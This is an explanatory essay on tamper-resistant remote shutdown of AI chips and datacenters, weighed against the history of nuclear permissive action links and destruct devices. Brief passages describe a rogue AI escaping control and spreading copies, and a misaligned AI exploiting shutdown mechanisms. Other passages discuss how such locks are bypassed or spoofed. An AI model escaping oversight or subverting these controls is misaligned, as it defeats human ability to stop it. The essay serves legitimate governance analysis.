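# Tamper-Resistant Remote Disablement of AI Datacenters, Judged by the Nuclear Use-Control Record

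## What is remote disablement, and why compare it with nuclear locks?

Remote disablement means stopping or crippling AI chips, or a whole datacenter, by sending a command from elsewhere or by withholding an approval the machines need to run. It is one tool of compute governance, the branch of AI policy that works through computing power ("compute"). Cloud companies can already cut off customers remotely. Stronger forms, which build the control into the chip so that even its owner cannot bypass it, exist mostly as published designs. Some people who write about those designs cite as a precedent the coded locks that the United States has fitted to nuclear weapons since the 1960s.

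*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) makes the usual case for governing AI through compute. Data, algorithms and trained models are hard to control because people can share them easily. Chips are easier to control because they are physical objects that a seller can withhold, and a few companies dominate several steps in making them. A large number of chips in one place also draws enough electricity for outsiders to notice.

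### The parts of an AI datacenter, and the places to stop it

In an AI datacenter, chips called accelerators carry out the arithmetic of AI models. Many are graphics processing units (GPUs), originally developed for drawing images. The accelerators sit in servers, the servers stand in racks with cooling equipment, and a fast network joins thousands of accelerators into a cluster that can work on one model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) estimates that 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators draw about 130 megawatts of power. Each device also runs firmware, the low-level software that starts the hardware and controls its basic functions, which the manufacturer can update.

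Cutting the main and backup power stops everything in the building, including unrelated computing, so Scher and Thiergart advise against housing AI servers with other computing. An outsider can verify the shutdown from the site's power draw or from thermal images. An operator can instead unplug only the AI servers. Inspectors could easily confirm this, since accelerators need racks, cooling and networking to work, and chips stacked on a table are plainly idle. Either way, someone at the site or the power company has to carry out the order.

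Restricting a cluster's network limits what it can do without turning it off. Training a large model requires thousands of closely connected chips, while running a finished one takes dozens or a few hundred, so a limit on traffic between groups of chips would block training and leave much everyday use unaffected. But this difference in networking needs is shrinking. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites startups that have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) across continents at ordinary internet speeds.

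A cloud provider, which rents out computing in its own datacenters, can suspend a customer's account. Ansari counts this among the controls that can be deployed now. But a customer can move to a provider in another country, and a company with its own machines has no account to suspend.

The remaining options are on the chip. A firmware update could make existing accelerators require an operating license, a digitally signed approval to run for a limited time or amount of work. Scher and Thiergart think this might take one to three years to develop and consider it very unlikely to hold up against a state, although security cameras around the chips would help. The most ambitious plan, Petrie's (2025) *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, would build the check into the circuits themselves. It would spread thousands of small "security blocks" across each new chip, each controlling whether some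 part of the chip's ordinary work can run.

A control built closer to the chip depends less on the datacenter operator's cooperation but more on engineering that nobody has finished. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) gives datacenter-level monitoring and restriction its top readiness grade, meaning they face no technological hurdles. It gives mechanisms inside the hardware its lowest grade, meaning they lack even a working prototype.

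### What the switch would be for

The most immediate reason for remote disablement is that chips are stolen and diverted. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips, but smugglers still get some through. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, was an early description of an on-chip remedy. It compares an operating license to a software product key, except that the manufacturer or a regulator must keep renewing the license. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes the license as a temporary password for a set quantity of computation. Once the chip has used up that quantity, it shuts down or slows down, which makes it less useful to smugglers.

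Another purpose of remote disablement is to stop an AI system that has escaped human control. Barnett and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discuss an emergency in which a datacenter is running a rogue autonomous AI. If the system is confined to datacenters, they consider shutting it down fairly straightforward technically, though finding it may be harder. If copies have spread to personal computers, they are unsure whether a shutdown is technically feasible at all. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) adds that some tasks cannot simply end. For example, a system that is driving a vehicle has to hand over to something else. Sastry and colleagues also warn that a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend, could exploit a remote shutdown mechanism to disable computing infrastructure.

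The remaining purpose is to enforce an agreement between states. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) observe that major states will not accept serious limits on their own AI work without credible assurance that competitors do the same. They propose sealing a separate "guarantee processor" in with each AI chip. This processor could prove to outsiders how the chip is being used and, if the parties wish, enforce rules on that use.

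These are different problems. A smuggler has the chips in an unknown place and can spend months trying to break the lock. In the runaway-AI case, the datacenter's operators probably want the machines off as much as anyone, but they lack a fast way to do it. Under a treaty, the opponent may be a government that owns the chips and has national laboratories to work on them. Petrie designs mainly against a covert non-state project with about a billion dollars to spend, and lists a state with physical possession as the more ambitious case. A lock good enough for export control could therefore offer very little protection under a treaty.

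### Permission and command

Remote controls differ most in what happens when no message arrives. Under permissive control, a device must receive approval to work. A prepaid electricity meter, for example, cuts the power when its credit runs out, without anyone sending an order. Under command disablement, a device works until it receives an order to stop. A stolen phone with a remote lock keeps working until the owner's order reaches it, so a thief can prevent the lock by keeping the phone off the network.

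The argument for requiring permission to run is strong when a chip's owner is unfriendly. Petrie observes that there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to a shielded chip in an unknown location with no internet connection. Petrie and colleagues hold that withholding a license is the only reliable remote off-switch, because the owner controls what information reaches the device and can block a stop message. Petrie's security blocks therefore form a dead man's switch. They stop the machine when approvals stop arriving, so the owner gains nothing by cutting the connection.

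The argument is weaker for an emergency. A license already issued keeps the chip running until the allowance is spent. Petrie suggests making licenses last for some days, so that a broken cable does not idle honest users, but that is a long time to wait if the chips are running a rogue AI. In a cooperative datacenter, a telephone call and a power switch would be quicker. Shorter licenses would reduce the delay, but the chips would need more frequent contact with the authority, and innocent interruptions would be more likely to stop them. Permissive control also has a weakness that command disablement lacks. If somebody destroyed every copy of the keys that sign licenses, the chips would stay off permanently.

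### How a chip checks an approval

A license is useful only if the chip can tell it from a forgery. The designs rely mostly on a pair of mathematically linked numbers. The authority keeps one, the private key, secret and uses it to compute a digital signature for each message. Anyone with the other, the public key, can check that the holder of the private key signed the message and that nobody has altered it since. Because the public key doesn't help anyone produce new signatures, Petrie's design wires it into the chip, where a thief who extracts it learns nothing useful.

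Signatures alone do not prevent replay, in which someone records a genuine message and sends it again later. An owner could keep feeding a chip the same valid license indefinitely. To prevent this, the chip in Petrie's scheme generates a random nonce, a number used only once, and sends it to the authority, probably through the owner. The authority signs a license for that nonce, and the chip accepts no license made for any other. With 128-bit nonces, Petrie estimates the chance that a new one matches any of 36 trillion earlier licenses at about 1 in 10<sup>25</sup>. The messages can pass through untrusted parties, and the chip does not need a network connection. Scher and Thiergart note that a license could arrive on a physical drive.

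Attestation sends proof in the other direction, from the hardware to a distant regulator. The hardware signs a report of what it is and what software it is running, so the regulator doesn't have to rely on the owner's word. This guards against spoofing, which means passing off a false message, location or signal as real. CNAS mentions that Google already uses on-chip checks to verify remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its datacenters. Attestation has a different security problem, because the chip must hold its own private key to sign a report, and anyone who extracts that key can make the chip appear to be anything.

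### Several hands on the switch, and what "mutual" means

An authority can also split its power with a quorum, a rule that an order is valid only if a set number of key holders in a group agree, say three out of five. Its effect depends on whether the control is permissive. If an order to stop needs three of five signatures, three key holders must sign to stop the machine. If a license to run needs *k* of *n* signatures, key holders can stop the machine by not signing, and it takes *n* − *k* + 1 of them to do so. With five key holders, that is three if the license needs three signatures, one if it needs all five, and five if it needs only one.

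"Mutual" remote disablement between rival states can take two forms. In a reciprocal arrangement, each state can stop the others' clusters. In a joint arrangement, all of them must approve before anyone runs a large cluster, so each can stop everyone, itself included. Petrie and colleagues describe licenses that all or a majority of a group of governments would have to sign. They also describe licenses that any one of several governments could grant, which would have nearly the opposite effect because no single government could cut off the chip's owner.

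### Where the nuclear comparison comes from

In 2024, Sastry and colleagues proposed dividing a "start switch" for large AI training runs among several parties, who would use digital votes and vetoes. Modified chips would begin processing a workload only after every party had cryptographically signed it. They call the proposal speculative and suggest that only extreme scenarios may justify it. They also note that it would make it harder for anyone to act alone but would give each veto holder great power. As precedent they cite the permissive action link, or PAL, which they describe as a security system that requires multiple authorized individuals to unlock a nuclear weapon.

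That description merges two separate things, the PAL and the two-person rule. According to the US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a PAL is a device in or attached to a weapon system that prevents arming or launch until someone inserts the right code. The definition doesn't specify how many people must be involved. The two-person rule, which the same document lists under procedural security, requires at least two certified people to be present whenever anyone has authorized access to a nuclear weapon, each able to notice if the other does something wrong. The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) says the rule is meant to prevent an incorrect or unauthorized act by a lone individual, and the Department of Energy's *Two-Person Concept (TPC)* calls it a "concept of operations". The two can work together, as with some early mechanical locks whose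 combinations could be split between two people, but a lock with a single code known to one person is still a PAL.

Coded locks (PALs) and the two-person rule are easy to confuse, and the difference matters for chips. A coded lock keeps out any number of people who lack the code, but it doesn't stop a trusted person who has it. The two-person rule is meant to stop that person, but it is useless once thieves have taken the weapon. In the AI proposals, the operating license corresponds to the PAL, and the quorum of signers is the closest equivalent to the two-person rule. Ansari explicitly compares multiparty control of training runs to a "two-person rule" and adds that no prototype exists. The long service of PALs is therefore some evidence that a device can enforce a code, but not that several governments can share one.

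The comparison is also loose because the two locks have different jobs. A nuclear weapon stays locked for nearly all its life, and its owners hope never to send the code. A datacenter makes money by running, so a permissive lock on it must open correctly day after day, on a great many chips, and every failure costs somebody money. Use control, meaning the devices and procedures that permit authorized use of a weapon and prevent deliberate unauthorized use, also has a more forgiving standard in at least one respect. The Department of Energy's *Use Control* defines it as allowing timely authorized use while "precluding or delaying" an unauthorized detonation. Delay helps when armed guards are on their way to recover the weapon. If a smuggled accelerator is in an unknown warehouse, no one is coming to recover it, so its lock would have to hold for as long as the chip was worth using.

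## What do nuclear use-control devices do?

The United States built coded locks because it had put nuclear weapons in places where its control over them was weak. During the 1950s it sent weapons to Europe to defend NATO, the Western military alliance. An ally often owned and operated the aircraft or missile, while American custodians kept the warhead until the order to use it came. US law required American custody, but in practice the custodians' control could be weak.

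### A sentry with a carbine

In late 1960, members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the nuclear program for Congress, toured weapon sites in eight countries. According to a much-repeated account, they saw a German or Turkish aircraft on a runway, ready to take off, with working nuclear weapons aboard and a foreign pilot in the cockpit. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When the visitors asked what he would do if the pilot suddenly took off, he said he would shoot the pilot, and Harold Agnew, a weapons physicist advising the committee, told him to shoot the bomb.

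Ross Anderson's *Nuclear Command and Control* (2020), a textbook chapter on security engineering, attributes this account to Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser. Some details are unclear, including which country the sentry was in, but the main point has better support. At a closed hearing of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962), the committee's chairman, Chet Holifield, recalled that the allies had the weapons for all practical purposes and that the United States had only "token custody". He feared sabotage and espionage in countries with unstable governments, or a "Colonel's Revolt" in which officers seized the weapons. On the trip, Agnew suggested as a remedy an electronic device with a master control in American hands.

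Kennedy ordered the locks on June 6, 1962. The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), usually cited as National Security Action Memorandum 160 (NSAM 160), committed the government to buying them for every nuclear weapon in NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held it. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, Kennedy and his national security adviser stopped sending weapons to the allies until plans for the locks were under way. The order came four months before the Cuban missile crisis, although Anderson presents it as a response to the crisis.

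Attached to the order was a memo in which Wiesner set out four things a lock might be for:

1. stopping a single psychotic individual;
2. meeting the legal and political requirements of US control;
3. stopping American or allied troops from using the weapons without authority during a crisis or in battle;
4. making the weapons useless to an organized group or foreign power that seized them by force.

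Anderson says the government justified the policy to Congress as protection against foreigners, although the crazed officer was at the top of Wiesner's list. Anderson reads too much into the order of the list, which runs from the easiest technical problem to the hardest. Wiesner thought the hardware then available would probably be decisive against a lone psychotic and would certainly deter unauthorized use by troops. But dealing fully with a forcible seizure, he wrote, would require developing a weapon that destroyed itself when someone tried to bypass the lock.

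He also wrote in his memo that the code could be held at any level of command. If circumstances demanded, headquarters could give it to the American custodian in the field, which would return the weapon to the readiness and control it had before it had a lock. Control of a locked weapon therefore depends on who has the code, just as control of a licensed AI chip depends on who has the key that signs its licenses.

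The military objected that the locks might leave American troops with weapons they couldn't use if a nuclear explosion destroyed a headquarters or communications failed. General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that a device hurried into service could in effect disarm the United States. The worry was plausible, since Holifield's party had found one base that depended on commercial and local telephone lines to reach the NATO commander in Paris. The committee wanted locks where allies might get hold of a weapon, but saw no need for them on American ships.

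Wiesner answered that the device was too simple to make the weapons less reliable, and that any place able to receive an order to fire could also receive a number. According to Bellovin's *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (2004), a set of slides by a computer-security researcher, the generals were won over instead by the prospect of moving locked weapons close to the front without the risk that Soviet troops would capture and use them. Even so, the services were slow to adopt the locks.

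### The devices by function

The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Matters Handbook* lists the PAL among several controls, some of which are not on the weapon. Crews of land-based missiles and submarines need a code from outside before they can launch, and bomber crews need one to operate a circuit that prepares their bombs and cruise missiles for use. The code reaches them in a message sent after the president authorizes an attack. These controls restrain the crew but would not stop a thief who had taken the warhead without the missile.

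The Department of Defense manual *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) includes a cruder method that needs no code. The owner removes a critical part of the weapon or its launch system and stores it securely elsewhere until the order arrives.

A PAL, a permissive control, works on the weapon itself, so it remains useful after a theft. The 1996 manual claims only that a PAL delays people who are deliberately trying to cause an unauthorized detonation, while making authorized use easy. A PAL can also work alongside a code on the launcher. On B-1 bombers standing alert, the PALs were already open before takeoff, but the crew still could not use the weapons until a separate authorization code arrived.

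Two other devices disable a working weapon. With a command disablement system, a person can manually and non-violently disable essential components, which makes the warhead inoperable. An active protection system senses an attempt to reach the critical components and automatically damages or destroys them.

The choice between command disablement and active protection depends on whether anyone will be there to act. A guard who starts a command disablement system can judge whether the weapon is about to be lost, but he has to be alive, present and willing. Active protection keeps working after thieves have taken the weapon, but its sensors can't detect the motive for an intrusion, so a clumsy repair could look much like an attack.

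Command disablement is less like a remote off-switch for AI chips than its name suggests. The handbook requires a person to start the process and allows the system to be inside or outside the weapon, but it describes no signal sent from a distant headquarters. Such a system also would not stop a missile in flight, which is a separate problem. The off-switches in the chip proposals would have to work on machines with no friendly personnel nearby. For the comparable case of a stolen weapon, the handbook relies on locks and automatic protection.

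The last device is the trajectory sensing subsystem, which keeps the arming circuit from working until the weapon has gone through the conditions of its expected flight. It mainly guards against accidents, but it also hinders a thief, who would need the launch system as well as the warhead. Anderson describes the broader American rule as "authorization, environment, intent". The national leadership must have authorized the weapon's use, the weapon must have sensed the right surroundings, and the officer in command must have unambiguously ordered it. Atomic demolition munitions had no flight to sense, because ground troops carried them to their targets and set them off with timers, so a special container took the place of the sensor.

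According to the handbook, not every weapon has every use-control feature, and only some have command disablement or active protection. The differences depend partly on where a weapon is kept. A submarine at sea is hard to rob, carries no foreign custodians and can be difficult to reach by radio, so a lock that needs a message from shore does less there to prevent theft or misuse and is more likely to block an authorized launch. Bellovin reports that submarine missiles received a use-control system only by 1997.

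### From a dial to twelve digits

The crash program of 1962 chose devices according to what each weapon could readily take. Bombs for aircraft and warheads for longer-range missiles were to get an electromechanical lock that needed a preset number. Bombs that could not easily take one would have a mechanical combination lock until something better was available. For those bombs and for short-range missiles and artillery shells, the custodians would keep a plug needed for arming in a safe that could destroy its contents. The plan assigned no specific hardware to the Davy Crockett, a nuclear weapon small enough for frontline infantry, because of its size and how far forward it might be used. According to the White House memo, the full program was expected to be complete by August 1964.

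Later locks fall into lettered categories, according to Bellovin's research and the Nuclear Weapon Archive, an online reference work. The published lists have no Category E.

| Lock | Code | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical combination lock | Three digits, later four | Opened by hand; two people could each know half of the later codes |
| Category A | Four digits | Electromechanical switch, intended for missiles |
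| Category B | Four digits | Could be operated from the cockpit, relocked and given a new code; later versions limited wrong tries |
| Category C | Six digits, one code | Limited tries, then lockout |
| Category D | Six digits, several codes | Different codes for different groups of weapons; limited tries |
| Category F | Twelve digits, several codes | As Category D, with the longer code |

The limit on wrong tries probably did as much for security as the longer codes. Without a limit, someone with a stolen weapon and enough time could try all 10,000 four-digit codes. If a lock allowed ten guesses, for example, the chance of hitting the right code would be 1 in 1,000 with four digits and 1 in 100 billion with twelve. The codes may have stopped at twelve digits because, according to Anderson, the US weapons laboratories found longer ones unusable under battlefield conditions.

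A limit on tries lets anyone who can enter codes lock out the rightful user by deliberately entering wrong ones. How serious this is depends on whether and how the lock can be reset. The Nuclear Weapon Archive describes the later Category B lock as shutting until someone resets it, while Bellovin writes that too many wrong codes permanently disable the weapon. The two accounts may simply describe different generations of lock.

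Relocking a weapon and changing its code, which engineers call rekeying, lets headquarters take back control without physically retrieving the weapon. Commanders might release codes to the field during a crisis that then passes. Without rekeying, everyone who had seen a code could still unlock the weapon.

Several codes were needed because war plans changed. In the 1960s and 1970s, Anderson explains, American doctrine moved from massive retaliation toward a measured response, and the president needed to be able to unlock one batch of weapons, such as all the nuclear artillery in Germany, while the rest stayed locked. A single message therefore had to unlock every weapon in the batch and no others. Other codes let crews train without unlocking anything.

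Maintenance made this harder, because a technician who unlocks one bomb to change its battery must not learn how to unlock the whole arsenal. The system therefore needs a one-way relationship between codes, so that headquarters can work out a weapon's code from a master code but nobody can work out the master code from a weapon's code. Anderson states that US systems now use public-key cryptography for this. Bellovin, writing earlier, found no sign of it in the PALs themselves and reported that a prototype from the late 1980s never went into service. Both accounts can be true, since the cryptography may be in the equipment that handles the codes and not in the lock.

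That equipment is a large part of the use-control system. Sandia Lab News' *Modernized system to manage codes for nation's nuclear weapons complete* describes a multiyear project at Sandia, the laboratory that designs the PALs, to replace the hardware and software that manage their codes. The equipment is at command headquarters and at bases in the field, and it first came into operation for the weapons in Europe. A licensing scheme for AI chips would need similar equipment, but it would have to serve far more locks and handle much more frequent messages.

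### A weapon that ruins itself

An attacker can defeat a lock by picking it, which for a PAL means finding the code, or by bypassing it, as a car thief does by starting the engine without the key. Longer codes and limits on the number of tries help only against picking. Early PALs were weak against bypass. Their designers relied on making them hard to reach and, in some cases, on misleading markings to confuse anyone without the manual. Bellovin concludes that getting past them was difficult but possible.

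According to Peter Stein and Peter Feaver's *Assuring Control of Nuclear Weapons* (1987), scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory in California gave up on building an indestructible lock in 1961 and worked instead on a system that would make the weapon unusable if someone interfered with its PAL. By 1964 they had shown that the idea worked. Category D and F locks use a perfected version. After too many false codes or an attempted bypass, the weapon is permanently inoperative and has to go back to the factory for reassembly.

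The Livermore approach is easier than building an unbreakable lock, since no barrier can hold forever against an attacker with good tools and unlimited time. The weapon only has to detect the attack and ruin itself before the attacker gets through. Wiesner had asked for this in 1962, when he told Kennedy that existing devices could not guarantee the safety of a seized weapon. The drawback is that if a weapon is disabled by accident, its owner can't restore it just by entering the right code.

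Stein and Feaver report that experts at the time believed a thief who had the weapon, a set of drawings and the technical skill of a national laboratory would still be unable to detonate it without the code. Admiral Gerald Miller had been more careful in testimony to a House subcommittee in 1976, describing PALs as devices developed to "reduce the probability of an unauthorized nuclear detonation". The two statements do not quite contradict each other, because Miller was describing the whole program, including many old locks, while Stein and Feaver were describing the best locks.

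Still, the strong claim is a belief, and the public record contains no test that would confirm it. Current official language is closer to the admiral's. The Department of Energy's order *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026) warns that the word "prevent" implies an absolute assurance that nobody can guarantee. The order classifies the specific times for which use-control equipment must delay an attacker. It also directs researchers to pursue technologies that would make it impossible to use a US weapon without authorization unless it was remanufactured. There would be little reason to make this a research goal if every weapon in the stockpile already met that standard.

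Outsiders cannot settle the question by studying the design, because the design is secret. Bellovin spent years on library research and requests for declassified documents, and he says they revealed little. He can document why the government wanted PALs, how long the codes are, and what happens after too many wrong ones. He labels the designs he offers "hypothesized" and concludes that he still knows nothing definite about how PALs work. People who cite the PAL as proof that tamper-resistant locks succeed are therefore relying on official confidence and the absence of any publicly known failure. Both are some evidence, but a rival government would not accept either for a lock on its own datacenters.

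Bellovin draws one lesson for ordinary computer security that doesn't depend on his guesses, which is that a designer should find the one path that every use has to take and block it. Petrie's security blocks for AI chips have a similar aim. But that path is much less obvious in a chip, which does many kinds of work billions of times a second, than in a nuclear weapon, which does one thing once.

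### Always and never

People who work on nuclear weapons call the goal of all these devices the "always/never rule". According to the Department of Defense, this means a weapon must go off whenever the president orders its use, and at no other time. It is easy to meet just one of these requirements, either by leaving the weapon unlocked so that it is ready whenever the president wants it, or by keeping it in pieces so that it can't go off.

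Lemnitzer complained in 1962 that PALs would guard against unauthorized use by making weapons less certain to work when ordered. Britain weighed this tradeoff differently for its submarines. Its government worried that an attack on the national leadership could leave a captain unable to arm his missiles, so it accepted less protection against unauthorized use by the crew. According to Anderson, the officers keep the arming material in safes on board, with a letter from the prime minister about when to use it.

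American policy now treats a weapon's failure to work as a security threat. The Department of Energy's *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2026) requires protection against "denial of authorized use", meaning any unauthorized act that would stop a weapon from working when ordered. Under the department's companion order on weapon surety, the possible effects of such an act include a false impression that the weapon is faulty. An enemy could achieve much of what sabotage would by convincing the owner that the weapons were broken.

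A control on AI chips must meet the same two conflicting demands, but "working" can mean either running or stopping, depending on the control. An operating license has to let honest users run their machines and prevent everyone else from doing so. An emergency stop has to shut the machines down when the authority orders it and at no other time.

Five tests follow from this record. No official document lists them in this form, but each corresponds to something the designers of nuclear controls had to achieve, and each also applies to a switch that disables a datacenter.

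1. Only a genuine order works. A secret code is one way to achieve this, and authentication is another. Miller told Congress that a nuclear release order travels with a coded proof that it is valid, almost all the way down to the weapon. For AI chips, the test covers both the license that lets them run and any command that stops them.

2. Possession does not allow bypass. Someone who has the device, and perhaps the drawings and a good laboratory, should still be unable to use it without approval. Where a design promises only delay, the delay has to be longer than the owner needs to get the device back or otherwise deal with the loss.

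3. No single insider can defeat or misuse the control. The two-person rule addresses people who handle finished weapons, but a lock can also be compromised before it leaves the factory. The Department of Energy therefore requires measures against components with malicious content that could override use control, and checks on stockpiled weapons to confirm that nobody has altered the use-control devices.

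4. It does not trigger by accident. For a nuclear weapon this mostly means no accidental detonation, though a device that ruins the weapon by mistake is also a failure. For a datacenter, the accident would be a shutdown that nobody ordered, possibly on thousands of machines at once.

5. It works when ordered. A weapon has to fire on a valid order even after an attack has damaged the communications and killed some of the people who send orders. A shutdown order has to stop the chips even if the operator is uncooperative or the network is down, and an approval to run has to reach the people entitled to it.

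## Why do nuclear missiles have no remote destruct device?

Nobody can recall an American nuclear missile or destroy it remotely after launch. Test missiles carry a remote destruct device, so engineers know how to build one. The usual explanation is that armed missiles don't carry one for fear that an enemy would learn to trigger it. That fear matters for AI chips too, because a radio order that destroys a missile is the closest nuclear counterpart to an order that shuts down a datacenter remotely.

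### The button on the test range

The Air Force tests its Minuteman III missiles by firing them, with dummy warheads, from California into the Pacific. According to *The 1970s ICBM 'Window of Vulnerability' Still Lingers* (von Hippel, 2024), each stage of a test rocket has an explosive charge attached to its side. If the missile veers off course while its engines are burning, a command sets off the charges, which split the stages open so they lose power and fall into the sea.

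The range safety officer gives that command. The physicist Frankel (1990) mentions two cases in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*. After the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, an officer destroyed its boosters remotely. During the third test of the Trident II submarine missile, an officer came within seconds of destroying it.

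A remote destruct device is easier to operate and secure on a test range than on an armed missile. The range safety officer deals with one missile at a time, on a planned date, and a stolen code could ruin only the test it was made for. An armed missile would need a destruct system that worked at any hour over most of the globe and stayed secure against a hostile government for years.

The National Interest's *The U.S. Navy Wants Nuclear Missiles That Self-Destruct Themselves* reports that the Navy has looked into test missiles that destroy themselves automatically when they stray. An automatic device needs no radio code that someone could steal. But it can only detect that a missile is off course. If a rogue crew fired a missile at Moscow, the missile would stay on course and the device would not trigger.

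### Who refused, and why

General Thomas Power gave the best-known statement of the military's reason. Power, who led the Strategic Air Command and its bombers and land-based missiles from 1957 to 1964, said that a recall or self-destruct mechanism would give enemy agents a way to "dud" the weapon. Allen and Levin (2024), in *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight*, take the remark from Eric Schlosser's book *Command and Control* and give no date for it, but Power probably made it during or near his years in command. Schlosser also writes that the command kept destruct devices off operational missiles because the Soviets might find a way to blow up all the missiles in flight.

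Von Hippel, an emeritus professor at Princeton, gives a similar reason, that the destruct code might leak to an enemy. He cites only Frankel's article, which answers this worry at length but names no official who refused the device because of it. Frankel searched the archives of the Air Force and several defense contractors for an official study, and asked program managers and former senior officials, but found nothing. The military has published no calculation of the risk, so the public case for the refusal consists of a general's remark and later accounts by people who mostly disagree with the refusal.

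The fear is still reasonable. A stolen PAL code is of little use to a spy who is nowhere near the weapon, but a stolen destruct code would work by radio from a great distance, perhaps on many missiles at once. The enemy would use it during a war, when the owner most needed the missiles to work. A destruct device therefore makes the "never" half of the always/never rule easier to achieve and the "always" half harder.

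### The 1971 accidents agreement

On September 30, 1971, the United States signed an agreement with the Soviet Union on reducing the risk of nuclear war, in which it promised to try to stop a stray missile. Article 2 requires each side to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear detonation and could create a risk of war. The side whose weapon is involved must also make every effort to "render harmless or destroy such weapon without its causing damage".

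Frankel thought it remarkable that nearly two decades later the United States had deployed nothing that could do this to a missile in flight. He also found that many arms-control specialists had forgotten the clause, and that the US arms control agency had left it out of its summary of the agreement. The chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith, had written in 1980 that the agreement created an international obligation to make "every feasible effort" against accidental nuclear war.

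This is a weaker legal argument for destruct devices than Frankel suggests. The clause requires effort but doesn't require either side to build new equipment to make that effort succeed. A government with no way to destroy its missile could arguably comply by sending a prompt warning over the hot line. Still, the clause shows that both governments accepted responsibility for a weapon after it had left their control.

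### Frankel's destructive action link

Frankel proposed a "destructive action link", or DAL, named by analogy with the permissive action link. It is a form of command disablement, since the missile flies on unless an order arrives. He divided the job into five steps:

1. Detect the launch. Early-warning satellites that watch for the heat of Soviet rockets could also see American ones, and radar or sensors near the silos would provide a second source. Cruise missiles give off too little heat for this, so each would carry a small transmitter to announce its launch. Because they take hours to reach their targets, the announcement could wait until it no longer gave away the launch position.

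2. Inform a control center. The report would go to a center at the missile field or to others higher in the chain of command.

3. Decide. Only people with the authority to order a launch can say that a launch was unauthorized, so they must also hold the authority to destroy the missile. If the president delegates the power to launch to a lower level, the power to destroy has to go with it. At any level that cannot order a launch, different people should operate the launch and destruct equipment.

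4. Send the code. The signal would usually go through satellites, because the missile would soon be beyond the horizon.

5. Let the other country see the result. The owner would report the missile's position, time and path, so that the country under threat could watch the destruction for itself.

A missile is easiest to destroy while its rockets are still burning, when the equipment from the test range would be enough. But Allen and Levin put that phase at about five minutes, and Frankel thought that detecting a launch, judging it and sending an order could easily take longer. He therefore preferred to destroy the warheads in the middle of their flight, high above the earth. This would require a receiver and antenna on the part of the missile that carries the warhead, and these and the satellites would account for most of the cost.

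The radio link itself is easy. Frankel assumed 50 different codes of 32 bits each, with every code sent six times, or 9,600 bits. He allowed ten minutes to send them, with the transmitter silent for nine-tenths of that time, so the link would have to carry 160 bits per second. He calculated that the transmitter would need no more than 12 watts, even on a satellite far enough out to stay above one spot on the equator and with generous allowances for losses.

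### Guesses, eavesdroppers and spies

An enemy who wanted to destroy a missile could simply try codes at random. A 32-bit code has 2<sup>32</sup> possible values, or about 4.3 billion. A computer could run through them all quickly if the missile kept listening, so Frankel would have the missile accept only a limited number of tries. The chance of success is then the number of tries divided by the number of possible codes. With 100 tries:

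100 ÷ 4,294,967,296 ≈ 0.000000023

That is about 2 in 100 million. Each additional bit would halve the risk, so a designer who found it too high could easily reduce it.

Eavesdropping is harder to prevent, because the codes have to change periodically in case a spy has learned them, and the missile must send each new code to the control center. Frankel's solution was the one-time pad, which hides a message by combining it with a random key that both ends already hold. In his version, the sender compares the code and the key bit by bit and writes 1 where they match and 0 where they differ. If the code is 011010 and the key is 110110, the sender transmits 010011. The control center repeats the comparison with its own copy of the key and recovers 011010. An eavesdropper without the key learns nothing about the code, as long as nobody uses a key twice. But the keys must reach both ends in secret,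 so the system still depends on trusting the people who handle them.

Frankel proposed several protections against spies. A control center at a missile field would hold destruct codes for only a small part of the arsenal, which would limit the damage a spy there could do. At higher levels of command, he would store groups of codes in separate, protected places. PAL codes have to stay close to the president, who might need them during an all-out attack, but destruct codes can be farther away because an accidental launch would most likely happen in peacetime, with communications intact. He would also split individual codes among two or more centers, possibly with a quorum rule that allowed a code to be rebuilt from only some of its pieces.

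Frankel admitted that none of this reduces the risk of espionage to zero. McGeorge Bundy, who had been Kennedy's national security adviser, told him that a president "would want to be told that there is no risk". In response, Frankel proposed a second code, the disable code, that would permanently switch off a missile's destruct function. A government that had irrevocably decided on war would send it shortly before or after launching. The missile would then no longer respond to any destruct code, whether stolen or sent by its own government.

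The disable code is the cleverest part of the proposal, but it has drawbacks that Frankel does not discuss. It must be kept secret, since a spy or a rogue officer who obtained it could quietly remove the safeguard. It must also reach every missile when communications may be failing. Frankel reduced the first risk by keeping disable codes high in the chain of command, even if a crisis forced the president to delegate the launch codes.

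The disable code also works only because the missile's owner controls the whole system. Frankel wanted to protect a government from its own accidents and mutinies, and such a government can be trusted to turn off the safeguard when it means to fight. Under an AI treaty, the switch would be meant to restrain the government that owns the datacenter. If that government had a disable code, it could send the code just before breaking the agreement. Without one, it would have to accept that a rival might shut down its machines in a crisis, a risk the American military refused to take with its missiles.

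### Submarine captains and reckless presidents

Retired submarine commanders who spoke with Frankel also objected to the destruct link. They were "implacably opposed to PALs and extremely uncomfortable with DALs". They worried mainly that a DAL would make their weapons more complicated and less reliable. But when Frankel made them choose, they showed some preference for the DAL. He explained that a PAL can prevent a captain from firing, while a DAL only reverses what the captain has done after his job is over.

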